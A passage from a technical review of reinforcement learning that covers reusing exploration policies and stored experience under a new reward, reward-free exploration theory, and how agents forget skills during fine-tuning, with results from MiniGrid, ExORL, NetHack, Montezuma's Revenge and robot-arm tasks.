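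Three of the other exploration methods, RND, ICM and RIDE (which rewards actions with a large impact on the agent's representation of the state), did worse with their pretrained policies than with no pretraining in all but the two easiest environments. Parisi and colleagues explain that these methods reward prediction errors, and that MiniGrid is so simple and predictable that the errors vanish before the policy has learned to explore. The agents therefore had little exploratory skill to transfer, and the new scores had to overcome a fixed bias towards unhelpful actions. The agents without pretraining also had an advantage in this comparison because they continued to receive the intrinsic reward while learning the task.

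Adding scores can damage a good policy too. In a MiniGrid maze with 12 rooms, C-BET's exploration policy sometimes reached the goal before any training on the task. After the researchers added the new scores, the agent never learned to solve the maze. They attribute this to the random starting values of $f_e$, which disturbed the old policy on a route where a few wrong steps can keep the agent from the goal.

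*CFG-Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise. At each stage of the refinement, it combines the direction from a frozen exploration policy, $v_E$, with that from a trainable policy, $v_X$:

$$v_w = (1-w)\,v_E + w\,v_X$$

The weight $w$ controls how strongly the new policy influences the action. The exploration policy affects the data, but the algorithm returns only the trained policy.

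### Priors in unfamiliar states

A policy that depends on the current state may behave badly in states unlike those it trained on. *SFP* (Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges, 2022) avoids this with an extreme version of Tirumala and colleagues' approach. Its state-free priors predict the next action only from previous actions, often just the last one. Such a prior cannot locate a window handle, but it can learn that useful arm movements tend to continue in the same direction.

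Bagatella and colleagues trained their priors on 4,000 recordings of a simulated robot arm reaching for random points. They then used the priors to explore on other Meta-World tasks, such as opening a window, where the objects change as well as the reward. State-free priors did better on these tasks than priors that take the state as input, because the state-dependent ones received inputs unlike their training data. The state-dependent priors helped slightly more on the original reaching task. In an empty maze, 20 sample runs with a state-free prior covered 96% of the area, compared with 33% for random actions.

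The agent decides how much to use the prior by drawing its actions from a mixture:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\bar\pi(a)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the prior. A small network sets $\lambda$ for each state. Training raises $\lambda$ where the critic gives the prior's actions a higher value than the policy's own, and lowers it otherwise, so the agent can stop using the prior when it no longer helps.

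Another experiment shows that a prior can fail even when it encodes the right behavior. The researchers recorded well-trained walking robots and then trained new agents to move beyond a set distance, adding a constant error to every observation. With no error, a state-dependent prior transferred almost perfectly. As the error grew, its performance fell sharply because it no longer received the inputs it needed to produce the right behavior, while the state-free prior remained about as useful as before.

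State-free priors can only reproduce patterns from their data. Recordings of reaching contain no grasping, so the method did not solve a task that required picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

### Overconfident policies

An old policy can also fail by giving too little probability to necessary actions. This is common with behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. If a demonstrator uses some necessary action 10% of the time in a state, and the recordings include that state ten times, there is a 35% chance that the action never appears. A cloned policy may then never try it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) proves that in some environments, no amount of experience collected with such a policy is enough to learn a near-optimal one.

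Their remedy is to make the policy less certain where it has less data. In the simplest setting, with $A$ possible actions, it chooses each action with probability

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + 1}{T(s) + A}$$

where $T(s)$ is the number of times the state appears in the recordings and $T(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrator took that action there. With four actions, if a state appears three times and the demonstrator always went left, the policy goes left with a probability of 4/7 and tries each other action with a probability of 1/7. If it appears 300 times, each other action gets only 1/304. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere would also restore missing actions, but it would disrupt behavior that the policy had good reason to be sure of.

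For real robots and detailed simulations, the method estimates this uncertainty from the disagreement among many networks and adds matching noise to the demonstrated actions. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the new policy succeeded 23.5% of the time before further training, about the same as ordinary cloning at 22.2%. The researchers then ran each policy 2,000 times, trained a value function on the results and used it to pick the best of several actions the policy proposed. The new policy's success rate rose to 63.4%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary cloning and 47.6% with uniform noise. The tasks stayed the same in this experiment, but a success reward replaced imitation. In one test with a real robot, a policy trained to put corn in a pot had to learn a different task, picking up a banana. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for ordinary cloning.

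The gains may have little to do with exploration, however. On one task, the researchers used one policy to collect data and the other to propose actions at the end:

| Policy that collected the data | Policy that proposed the final actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Ordinary cloning | 68.1% |
| Ordinary cloning | Less confident | 82.7% |
| Less confident | Ordinary cloning | 29.4% |
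| Less confident | Less confident | 81.3% |

The less confident policy helped because it gave the value function a wider choice of actions at the end. The data it collected was no better. This evidence comes from a single task and one method of improvement, but it shows why a better result after changing the old policy doesn't prove that the agent explored better.

*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) addresses the problem of a policy that keeps repeating its most common behavior. If a demonstrator picks up the red cup 95% of the time and the blue cup 5% of the time, a cloned policy takes 20 attempts on average to try the blue one. Their policy also learns from demonstrations, but it is given a history of the states it has visited and a number specifying how widely its next actions should explore beyond those states. After an attempt with the red cup, requesting wide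 exploration makes the policy more likely to pick up the blue one.

In simulated robot-arm tests that didn't specify which of several possible tasks to complete, the method found the right one in a third to half as many attempts as ordinary cloning. Adding random noise to ordinary cloning also helped in this test, but it considerably reduced performance when the task was specified, probably because the noisy movements no longer completed it. In a simulated maze, the method found unknown goals sooner than several reinforcement learning methods that update their weights as they explore. However, it can only choose among behaviors similar to those in the demonstrations, so it couldn't obtain a new reward that requires different behavior.

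### Tasks that need the opposite behavior

Parisi and colleagues warn that an exploration policy can slow learning if the new task penalizes behavior that used to be interesting, such as touching objects that have become dangerous. The harm depends on how the agent uses the old policy. Suppose the old policy chooses some action with a probability of 0.99 in every state, and the new task requires avoiding it. Under a KL penalty, an agent that always avoids the action incurs a penalty of at least 4.6α on every step, or about 460α in total with a discount factor of 0.99. If the task reward is small, the agent may do better to keep taking the action. With C-BET, the new scores only have to outweigh the old ones, and a difference of 4.6 in favor of avoiding the action makes the two choices equally likely. With Behavior Transfer, the agent can learn to ignore the extra action that calls the old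 policy, but blind flights under that policy still trigger the unwanted behavior during training, which wastes some data and could be dangerous for a real robot.

Parisi and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of the old scores when the goals conflict, which requires knowing when the new task began. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that the evidence for reusing reward-free learning is strongest when the experimenter announces the change and then keeps the new reward fixed. An agent whose reward changes repeatedly without warning would also have to work out when its old policy had become useful again.

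## Reusing stored experience under a new reward

An exploration prior helps an agent gather new experience, but an off-policy agent also has old experience in its replay buffer. If only the reward changes, only the reward labels in that buffer are out of date. An experimenter who can compute the new reward for any stored step can correct them without running the agent again.

### Relabeling

Relabeling keeps the state, action and next state of each transition and replaces the reward with the one that the new reward function would have given. An off-policy algorithm then trains on the result. Suppose a robot's buffer holds the three transitions below, and reaching either the kitchen or the garden ends the episode. The old reward was 1 for reaching the kitchen, and the new one is 1 for reaching the garden. The table gives the values that Q-learning computes from these transitions alone, with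 a discount factor of 0.9:

| Transition | Old reward | Old value | New reward | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, go left, kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, go right, study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Study, go forward, garden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot learns to go left from the hall with the old reward labels and right with the new ones. It can learn this even if it has never walked from the hall to the garden in one episode. The second and third transitions can come from different days, because the value it learns for the study links them. Researchers call this stitching.

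Without the third transition, every new label would be 0, and nothing in the data would favor going right. Changing the network or algorithm could not make up for this lack of coverage of the new reward.

Relabeling old transitions with the new reward works with DQN, SAC and TD3 but not with standard PPO, which learns only from its current policy's actions. Relabeling also requires the dynamics to stay the same. In the experiments on pairs of robot-arm tasks, giving the old buffer to a fresh agent hurt performance, but the objects had changed along with the reward, so correct reward labels would not have made all the old transitions valid.

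The same method can also get more use out of data during pretraining. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) gives each stored transition several new skill targets, so experience from practicing one skill also helps train others.

### ExORL

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested relabeling on a large scale with a framework called ExORL. They collected 1 million transitions with each of the eight intrinsic-reward methods from URLB and another 1 million with a random policy. They then labeled the data with a task reward and trained new networks on it for 500,000 updates, with ten seeds. The training used offline reinforcement learning, so the networks learned only from the stored data and never acted during training.

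The tasks used simulated bodies such as the Walker, the Jaco arm, a running robot called Cheetah and a cart with a pole to swing upright. The learning algorithms were behavioral cloning, ordinary TD3 and three methods designed for offline use, including CQL and a version of TD3 that also imitates the data (TD3+BC).

Offline algorithms exist because a critic can overestimate the value of an action missing from its data. An online agent would try the action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline agent cannot do this, so most offline algorithms either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the values of unfamiliar ones.

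TD3 has no such protection, yet it usually beat all three offline algorithms on the exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data make this kind of error less likely and give the agent more pieces of behavior to stitch together. Staying close to the data can even hurt performance here, because the behavior in the data was not aimed at the task.

New networks trained on a single Walker dataset nearly solved standing and walking but did worse at running. On the pole and the arm, the best results matched or exceeded those of ordinary online training. Results on Cheetah fell well short of the best policy, probably because the data contained too little fast running. For the arm, random actions gave better data than any intrinsic reward. The agents exploring with intrinsic rewards had moved the arm out of its workspace, into positions that earned little reward.

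Networks trained only on later parts of the buffer did worse, so experience from earlier stages of exploration was also useful. URLB's fine-tuning discards this experience when it empties the buffer.

### Data gathered for one task and used for another

Yarats and colleagues also compared exploratory data with the replay buffer of a TD3 agent trained on one task, which in the main comparison was making the Walker stand. They relabeled both datasets with rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping, and trained a new TD3 agent on each relabeled dataset. Agents trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average.

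Part of this gap may come from TD3, which learns poorly from narrow data even when the task stays the same, and the average includes standing itself. But behavioral cloning and TD3+BC also failed to learn the other tasks from the standing buffer.

When agents were trained on the sum of a task reward and an intrinsic reward, data from one learning to stand were good enough to teach walking, but data from one learning to run forward were much less useful for running backward. Standing is part of walking, whereas an agent running forward passes through very different states from one running backward.

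When the researchers mixed the two kinds of data and kept the total at 1 million transitions, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%.

The failures in these experiments arose because the old goal had limited the stored experience. They cannot come from weights tied to the old goal, from forgetting or from lost plasticity, because every network started from random weights. A fine-tuned agent can gather the missing experience, but if its old policy keeps it away from the relevant states, its learning curve may look much like that of an agent whose skills do not transfer.

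### The same data in an old network and a fresh one

Experimenters can separate these causes by training the old network and a fresh one on the same relabeled buffer. If the fresh network learns the new task and the old one does not, the data were sufficient, and the problem is in the old weights or in how training changes them. If neither learns, poor coverage is the likely cause. If only the old network learns, its weights contain something useful that the fresh one could not get from the data.

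In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind without changing the reward. They trained a SAC agent to make the Quadruped run, using nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new SAC agent with the same settings, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. Both agents started from random weights, but the first started with an empty buffer, so the new agent's better performance was due to the stored data. The first agent had collected enough experience to learn the task but had become unable to use it.

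An experimenter who saw such a failure after changing the reward could easily blame the old goal. The experiment doesn't show how often that would be a mistake, since it covers one task and one unusual training setting.

A failure by the fresh network is harder to interpret. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of double DQN agents on Atari games. In each pair, one agent played and both learned from its data, with the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent.

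The data covered the right states but too few of the alternative actions. A skilled agent rarely takes bad actions, so a passive network can overestimate their value without being corrected. The passive agents did better relative to their active partners when those partners took more random actions. In another version of the experiment, both agents started from the same trained weights, and the active one kept playing with its policy frozen. The passive agent's performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

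The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. A fair version of the control should therefore let both networks collect some data of their own, as Nikishin and colleagues' new agent did. However, new data can also supply experience that the old buffer lacks, so success would no longer prove that the old experience was sufficient by itself.

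### What reward-free exploration can guarantee

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data would be enough for any later reward. Their agent first explores without a reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy from the stored data alone. In an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs on the order of

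$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term. With high probability, the same data then yield a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, even if an adversary chooses the rewards after seeing the earlier results.

For each state and step, the algorithm defines a reward for being in that state at that step and learns policies that reach it. It then collects data with a random mixture of all these policies. It can safely ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, and an episode lasts 100 steps, ignoring that state lowers expected return by at most 0.0001.

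Jin and colleagues proved that any algorithm guaranteed to cover every possible reward needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, while learning a single known reward takes about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. The difference is a factor of $S$, the number of states, so with 100 states it is roughly a hundredfold. They left open whether covering a short list of rewards, fixed in advance, would take fewer episodes.

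The amount of extra data needed to explore without the reward depends on the setting. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the theory of reward-free exploration to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) showed that exploring without the reward in linear MDPs is no harder in the worst case than learning with it.

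Jin and colleagues' guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length and unchanged dynamics. Their method also estimates the transition probabilities from the data and plans with them, so the guarantee shows that the data contain enough information, but not that a model-free network can extract it. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents show how much of the information in its data a network can fail to use.

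### Pretraining on unlabeled data and then training online

More recent methods use old data both to pretrain the networks and to learn the new task. In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) first train one policy to perform many skills, using intrinsic rewards computed from a stored dataset. When the task arrives, they pick the most suitable skill and fine-tune its actor and critic on a mixture of old and new data labeled with the task reward.

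They compared this with pretraining on the task reward itself and with giving the old data to a fresh network. The table shows final scores with the same underlying algorithm, IQL, on maze tasks for a four-legged robot and kitchen tasks for a robot arm. Some of the comparison scores come from earlier publications.

| Task and dataset | Fresh network, old data | Pretrained on the task reward | Pretrained without it |
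|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, "diverse" | 4 | 29 | 54 |
| Largest maze, "play" | 5 | 29 | 58 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 71 | 59 | 95 |
| Large maze, "play" | 56 | 51 | 88 |
| Kitchen, "partial" | 74 | 60 | 75 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" | 61 | 48 | 74 |

In four of the six rows, the fresh network beat the one pretrained on the same task. The data and the goal were the same, so the pretrained weights or the transition to online training must have caused the worse results. Of these options, pretraining without the task reward did best in every row, even though it was the only one that involved a change of reward. Cal-QL, a more specialized method, matched or slightly beat it on some of the smaller tasks but scored only 5 and 13 in the largest maze.

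Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage of training on many intrinsic rewards to better features. A critic trained on a single reward tended to give consecutive steps very similar features, a pattern known to accompany poor performance. Training on many rewards prevented this. Kim and colleagues expect less benefit when the dataset is narrow and already tailored to the task.

Kim and colleagues also tested the components separately and found that carrying over the critic helped more than carrying over the actor. This agrees with the results from the robot-arm pairs but not with those of Rajeswar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues had put the intrinsic and task rewards on the same scale. Without this step, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and ended much lower on tasks with frequent rewards. A mismatch of scale can therefore make a useful critic appear harmful.

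Other recent methods train a critic only once the task is known. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) pretrains only a policy, by imitation, then briefly trains a new critic on the old data before the agent starts to act. *DT-JEPA* (2026) also pretrains a policy without rewards and adds new critics for each task.

Ordinary relabeling is impossible if the agent can observe the new reward only by acting. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate the labels instead. Their method, SUPE, cuts old trajectories into short segments and learns a set of skills from them. On a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use next. SUPE also learns to predict the reward from the agent's new experience, and labels each old segment with the predicted reward plus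 a bonus for unfamiliarity. These labels encourage the agent to explore places where the reward might be, much as high starting values did in the corridor. SUPE consistently outperformed earlier methods across 42 tasks with rare rewards, and using the old data both to learn skills and as relabeled experience was important to this result.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, search for an unknown reward without retraining any network. At each step, their algorithm chooses a pretrained policy based on its expected return and how much visiting the states it leads to would reduce uncertainty about the reward. They have tested the algorithm only in a 9-by-9 grid.

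Pretraining cannot fully make up for gaps in the data. Sikchi and colleagues, who pretrained most of their models on ExORL data, name poor coverage of rewarded states as one reason such models choose the wrong policy for a new reward. Even with good coverage, a model may represent the reward inaccurately. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual method fits the reward across all states, which can make estimates of the few highest rewards inaccurate, although these rewards matter most to the agent.

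## Forgetting of skills during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can erase a skill before the agent can use it on the new task. The temporary drop in score in Breakout with invisible bricks was a possible sign of this. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) explains how such losses happen and tests whether preventing them restores transfer. Its tasks were chosen to require the old skill, so a conflict between goals is an unlikely reason for any failure.

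### How a skill disappears before the agent needs it

Suppose a robot arm can pick up and move a cylinder but cannot open a drawer. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move the cylinder. At first, every episode ends in front of the closed drawer, so all the training data come from there. Each update changes weights that the network also uses for grasping, and there are no grasping data to correct the damage. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an arm on this task, it forgot how to move objects before it had learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to relearn how to move them.

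CLOSE states are those an agent visits from the beginning, and FAR states are those it reaches only after some learning. Forgetting skills during fine-tuning is a much less familiar problem in supervised learning, where training usually draws examples from the whole task in random order. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behavior determines which examples it gets.

Wołczyk and colleagues describe two conditions that lead to this kind of forgetting. In a state coverage gap, the agent performs well in the far states but not in the close ones, as with the arm at the drawer. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of one that performs well everywhere. Its small mistakes add up, so it rarely reaches the far states, and its behavior there gets worse while training corrects its behavior in the close ones. This second gap can result from errors in imitating an expert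 or from a slight change of reward between pretraining and fine-tuning.

### A two-state example

The smallest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and a policy with a single parameter, $\theta$. From $s_0$, the agent moves to $s_1$ with probability $\theta$. Once in $s_1$, it stays there with probability $f_\theta = 2|\theta - 0.5|$. Every step that ends in $s_1$ earns 1, staying in $s_0$ earns 0, and going back from $s_1$ to $s_0$ costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting in $s_0$ is

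$$v_0(\theta) = 10 \cdot \frac{\theta\,(0.1 + 0.9 f_\theta)}{1 - 0.9 f_\theta + 0.9\,\theta}$$

| $\theta$ | Probability of staying in $s_1$ | Value of starting in $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

An agent pretrained only in $s_1$ can have $\theta = 0$, which makes it stay there forever, the correct behavior in that state. The new task starts in $s_0$, which this agent never leaves. Fine-tuning raises $\theta$ so that the agent leaves $s_0$, but this also makes it less likely to stay in $s_1$. Learning stops at $\theta = 0.11$, where any small change lowers the value. The best policy, $\theta = 1$, behaves in $s_1$ exactly as the pretrained agent did, but reaching it gradually would require passing through policies with lower value. If separate parameters controlled the two states, the agent could keep its old behavior in $s_1$,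 and the value would rise steadily to 10.

A second version illustrates the imperfect cloning gap. Staying in $s_0$ earns a reward of 0.99, returning to it carries no penalty, and a different formula links the two behaviors. The best policy again has $\theta = 1$ and a value of 10. A slightly flawed copy with $\theta = 0.95$ has a value of 9.58. Fine-tuning moves this copy to $\theta = 0.08$, which raises its value to 9.93, and the agent almost stops going to $s_1$. The final value is only slightly below the best, but the example shows that a small copying error can lead fine-tuning away from the best policy.

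Another toy problem shows why some agents forget more than others. An agent must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its only input is −1 on the way out and +1 on the way back, and it goes right with probability $\sigma(wo + b)$, where $o$ is the input and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has learned only the walk home. With $w = -4$ and $b = 0$, it goes left 98% of the time on the way back and already goes right 98% of the time on the way out. With $w = 0$ and $b = -4$, it walks home just as well but also goes left on the way out, and raising $b$ to fix the outward walk ruins the walk home. Two agents with the same skill can therefore differ greatly in how easily they lose it. Forgetting also got worse as Wołczyk and colleagues moved the apple farther away, because the agent then took longer to reach the part it already knew.

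### Four ways to retain a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four standard remedies from continual learning. Three of them add a term to the policy's loss. Behavioral cloning, as in the sequences of robot tasks, penalizes the current policy $\pi_\theta$ for departing from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$ in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of states from pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

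Kickstarting uses the same penalty in the states that the agent is visiting now:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KS}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

This difference determines where each method works. Behavioral cloning keeps the arm practicing its grasp while leaving it free to try anything at the drawer. Kickstarting makes the arm imitate the old policy at the drawer, where that policy is useless, and gives it no practice at grasping.

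Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_{*,i} - \theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_{*,i}$ is a pretrained weight, and $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly that weight affects the policy's outputs. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the penalty if $F_i$ is 100 but only 0.0001 if $F_i$ is 0.01. During fine-tuning, EWC needs only the pretrained weights and the $F_i$ values, not the old data.

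The last remedy, episodic memory, fills a protected part of the replay buffer (10% in these experiments) with transitions from the old task and adds no loss term. It works with SAC but not easily with PPO, which has no replay buffer.

None of the three penalties applies to the critic, because penalizing it had reduced transfer in the earlier experiments on sequences of robot tasks.

### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a sequence of robot tasks

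| Experiment | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Imitating a rule-based bot | Playing for the game's score | The training objective, from imitation to reward |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Playing from Room 7 onwards | Playing from the first room | The starting state, which adds new rooms |
| Robotic sequence | Unplugging a peg, then pushing an object around a wall | Hammering a nail and pushing an object, then the two old stages | Two new stages with their own objects and rewards |

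NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so an agent has to learn general strategies. The pretrained network had imitated 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, the strongest bot for the game. It rarely left the first level, although the bot regularly went deeper, so this is a case of the imperfect cloning gap. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with a parallel version of PPO, after first training its value output for 500 million steps with everything else frozen. An untrained critic therefore cannot explain what happened next:

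| Agent | Average NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

A pretrained policy that scored about 5,000 points lost its skill during ordinary fine-tuning, and the agent ended up scoring lower than one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the same weights with kickstarting raised the score to more than 10,000 points, double the previous best for a neural network in this setting.

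Preventing forgetting may not explain all of this difference. The researchers turned off PPO's bonus for random behavior when they used a retention method, and that bonus could itself degrade a good policy. The behavioral cloning agent also kept learning from the bot's own games, which are better than the pretrained network's. Earlier agents that used similar losses without pretrained weights scored only 2,090 and 2,809, which suggests that the extra teaching is not enough by itself, though those agents had smaller networks.

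In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained with PPO and an RND novelty bonus. It learned faster and scored higher with behavioral cloning than with ordinary fine-tuning or training from scratch. Its scores with behavioral cloning rose above those with ordinary fine-tuning at about 20 million steps, when the agent started to enter Room 7 and could use its old skill. EWC also beat training from scratch but leveled off at a lower score than ordinary fine-tuning.

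In the robotic sequence, which used SAC, the arm had to complete all four stages in one episode. Behavioral cloning achieved this 80% of the time, with episodic memory second and EWC third. Ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch, even though the fine-tuned agent had started with a 100% success rate on the last two stages.

Kickstarting was the best method in NetHack and failed completely in the other two experiments. In NetHack, the old policy was decent in whatever state the agent reached, so its guidance was useful throughout. In the other two, the agent began in states that the old policy had never been trained on.

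### Measuring skill in states the agent has not revisited

An agent that has forgotten nothing can still score low on the whole task if it never reaches the states where it is skilled. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore placed agents directly in those states at intervals during fine-tuning.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents were started in Room 7 to measure their success rate there. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rate dropped considerably while the agent was learning the earlier rooms. It began to recover once the agent entered Room 7 in normal play, but never returned to the pretrained level. With behavioral cloning or EWC, it stayed about the same. The agents also kept some general skill at exploring. Both fine-tuned agents left the first room quickly, although neither had seen it in pretraining.

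For NetHack, the researchers had AutoAscend play until it first entered a chosen level, saved 200 games at that point and had their agents continue from there. On level 4, kickstarting and behavioral cloning both preserved or improved performance. On a level based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment, behavioral cloning preserved the ability to solve the puzzle because its stored games include it. Kickstarting preserved this ability less well because its agents did not reach the puzzle early in training, so they did not practice it then.

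The robot arm lost its skill quickly. After 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing an object around a wall was already zero, even though the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. After 500,000 steps, these probabilities had fallen sharply everywhere. The arm later relearned the stage, but the probabilities did not return to their old values, so it had found a different solution. Each stage had its own output layer, so the forgetting must have come from changes to the hidden layers, which all the stages shared.

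Forgetting also increased with the wait. The researchers put between one and four new stages before the two familiar ones and measured forward transfer on the familiar stages. These are the results for pushing an object around a wall:

| New stages first | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
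| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit was never clearly different from zero, even with a single new stage. Behavioral cloning kept nearly all of the benefit regardless of the length of the wait, and 100 stored samples were enough for good performance, although performance dipped more at the start.

When the researchers moved the familiar stages to the beginning, the agent forgot nothing, and ordinary fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. The agent had the same skills and faced the same four stages in both versions, so only the order can explain the difference. Forgetting can therefore eliminate transfer even when the old skill is exactly what the new task needs, and the failure in the original order is not evidence that the skills were tied to an old goal.

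Forgetting can occur even when the close states involve the same task. In another sequence, the arm had to do its two familiar stages twice, the first time with a constant added to every observation. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, adding 0.1 caused some, and adding 1 made the arm forget the original stages completely. Across nine combinations of network width and depth, there was no clear relationship between size and forgetting.

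They also tested how much of the benefit came from the features by resetting the output layers before fine-tuning. Agents with behavioral cloning or EWC still learned faster than agents trained from scratch, but more slowly than when they kept their old output layers. Both the features and the policy evidently contributed.

### Retention when the reward conflicts with the old skill

In each of these experiments, the old behavior was a good way to earn the new reward. When behavioral cloning improves fine-tuning by preserving a skill, this shows that the skill was useful for that task, but not that it would be useful for any other reward. For example, a robot arm that can push an object around a wall may or may not have learned anything that helps it hold the object still.

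Retaining old skills can also hinder learning under a new reward. If a new reward penalized pushing the object, the cloning loss would keep training the arm to push it. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop a policy from improving if the pretrained policy is poor, and they leave open how to tell which behaviors an agent should keep. When a retained skill fails to transfer, it may be irrelevant to the new reward, or the retention penalty may be preventing the agent from adapting it. Varying the strength of the penalty, or letting it fade during training as the researchers did with kickstarting in NetHack, could help distinguish these explanations.

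A frozen policy used only for exploration avoids part of this problem, since the new policy doesn't have to resemble it.

### Preserving the old policy or the old data

An agent pretrained on stored data could preserve its policy and the data during fine-tuning, but published advice conflicts on which matters more. In one maze for a four-legged robot, a method that kept only the policy clearly beat one that kept only the data, while on a task for a simulated hand the result was the reverse. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving whichever has the higher return.

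They write $J(\pi_0)$ for the average return of the pretrained policy, $J(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$ for the average return of the trajectories in the dataset, and $J^*$ for the higher of the two. They then split the best performance during fine-tuning into three parts:

$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^* + \underbrace{\big(\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*\big)}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{\big(\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\big)}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

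If the policy starts with a return of 0.6, the data have an average return of 0.4, and the policy's return falls to 0.3 before rising to 0.9, then stability is −0.3 and plasticity is 0.6, for a net gain of 0.3. Plasticity here means improvement in return, not a network's ability to fit new targets.

Li and colleagues tested the rule in 63 settings, which combined 21 datasets for simulated robots with three pretraining methods, and ran each with ten seeds. The table gives averages after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1:

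| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Stability, better policy | Net gain, better policy | Stability, better data | Net gain, better data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.40 | 0.43 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| First collecting data with the old policy | −0.39 | 0.47 | −0.68 | −0.18 |
| Offline algorithm's penalties | −0.20 | 0.32 | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| Replay of old data | −0.38 | 0.42 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| Replay and a full reset of the weights | −0.62 | 0.40 | −0.77 | 0.10 |
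| Replay and the penalties | −0.12 | 0.27 | −0.61 | −0.17 |

Methods that preserved the policy won in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better than the data, and methods that replayed the data won in 19 of the 23 where the data were better. In the remaining eight settings, the policy and the data were about equal and the rule predicted a tie, which occurred only twice. Overall, the rule was right in 45 of 63 settings, whereas always predicting a win for methods that preserve the policy would have been right in 27.

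Combining replay with the offline algorithm's penalties caused the least forgetting in both halves of the table. But when the policy was better than the data, it also gave the smallest net gain, because it limited how much the agent could improve. When the data were better than the policy, resetting the weights improved on replay alone in just over half of the settings, so the pretrained weights were often not worth keeping.

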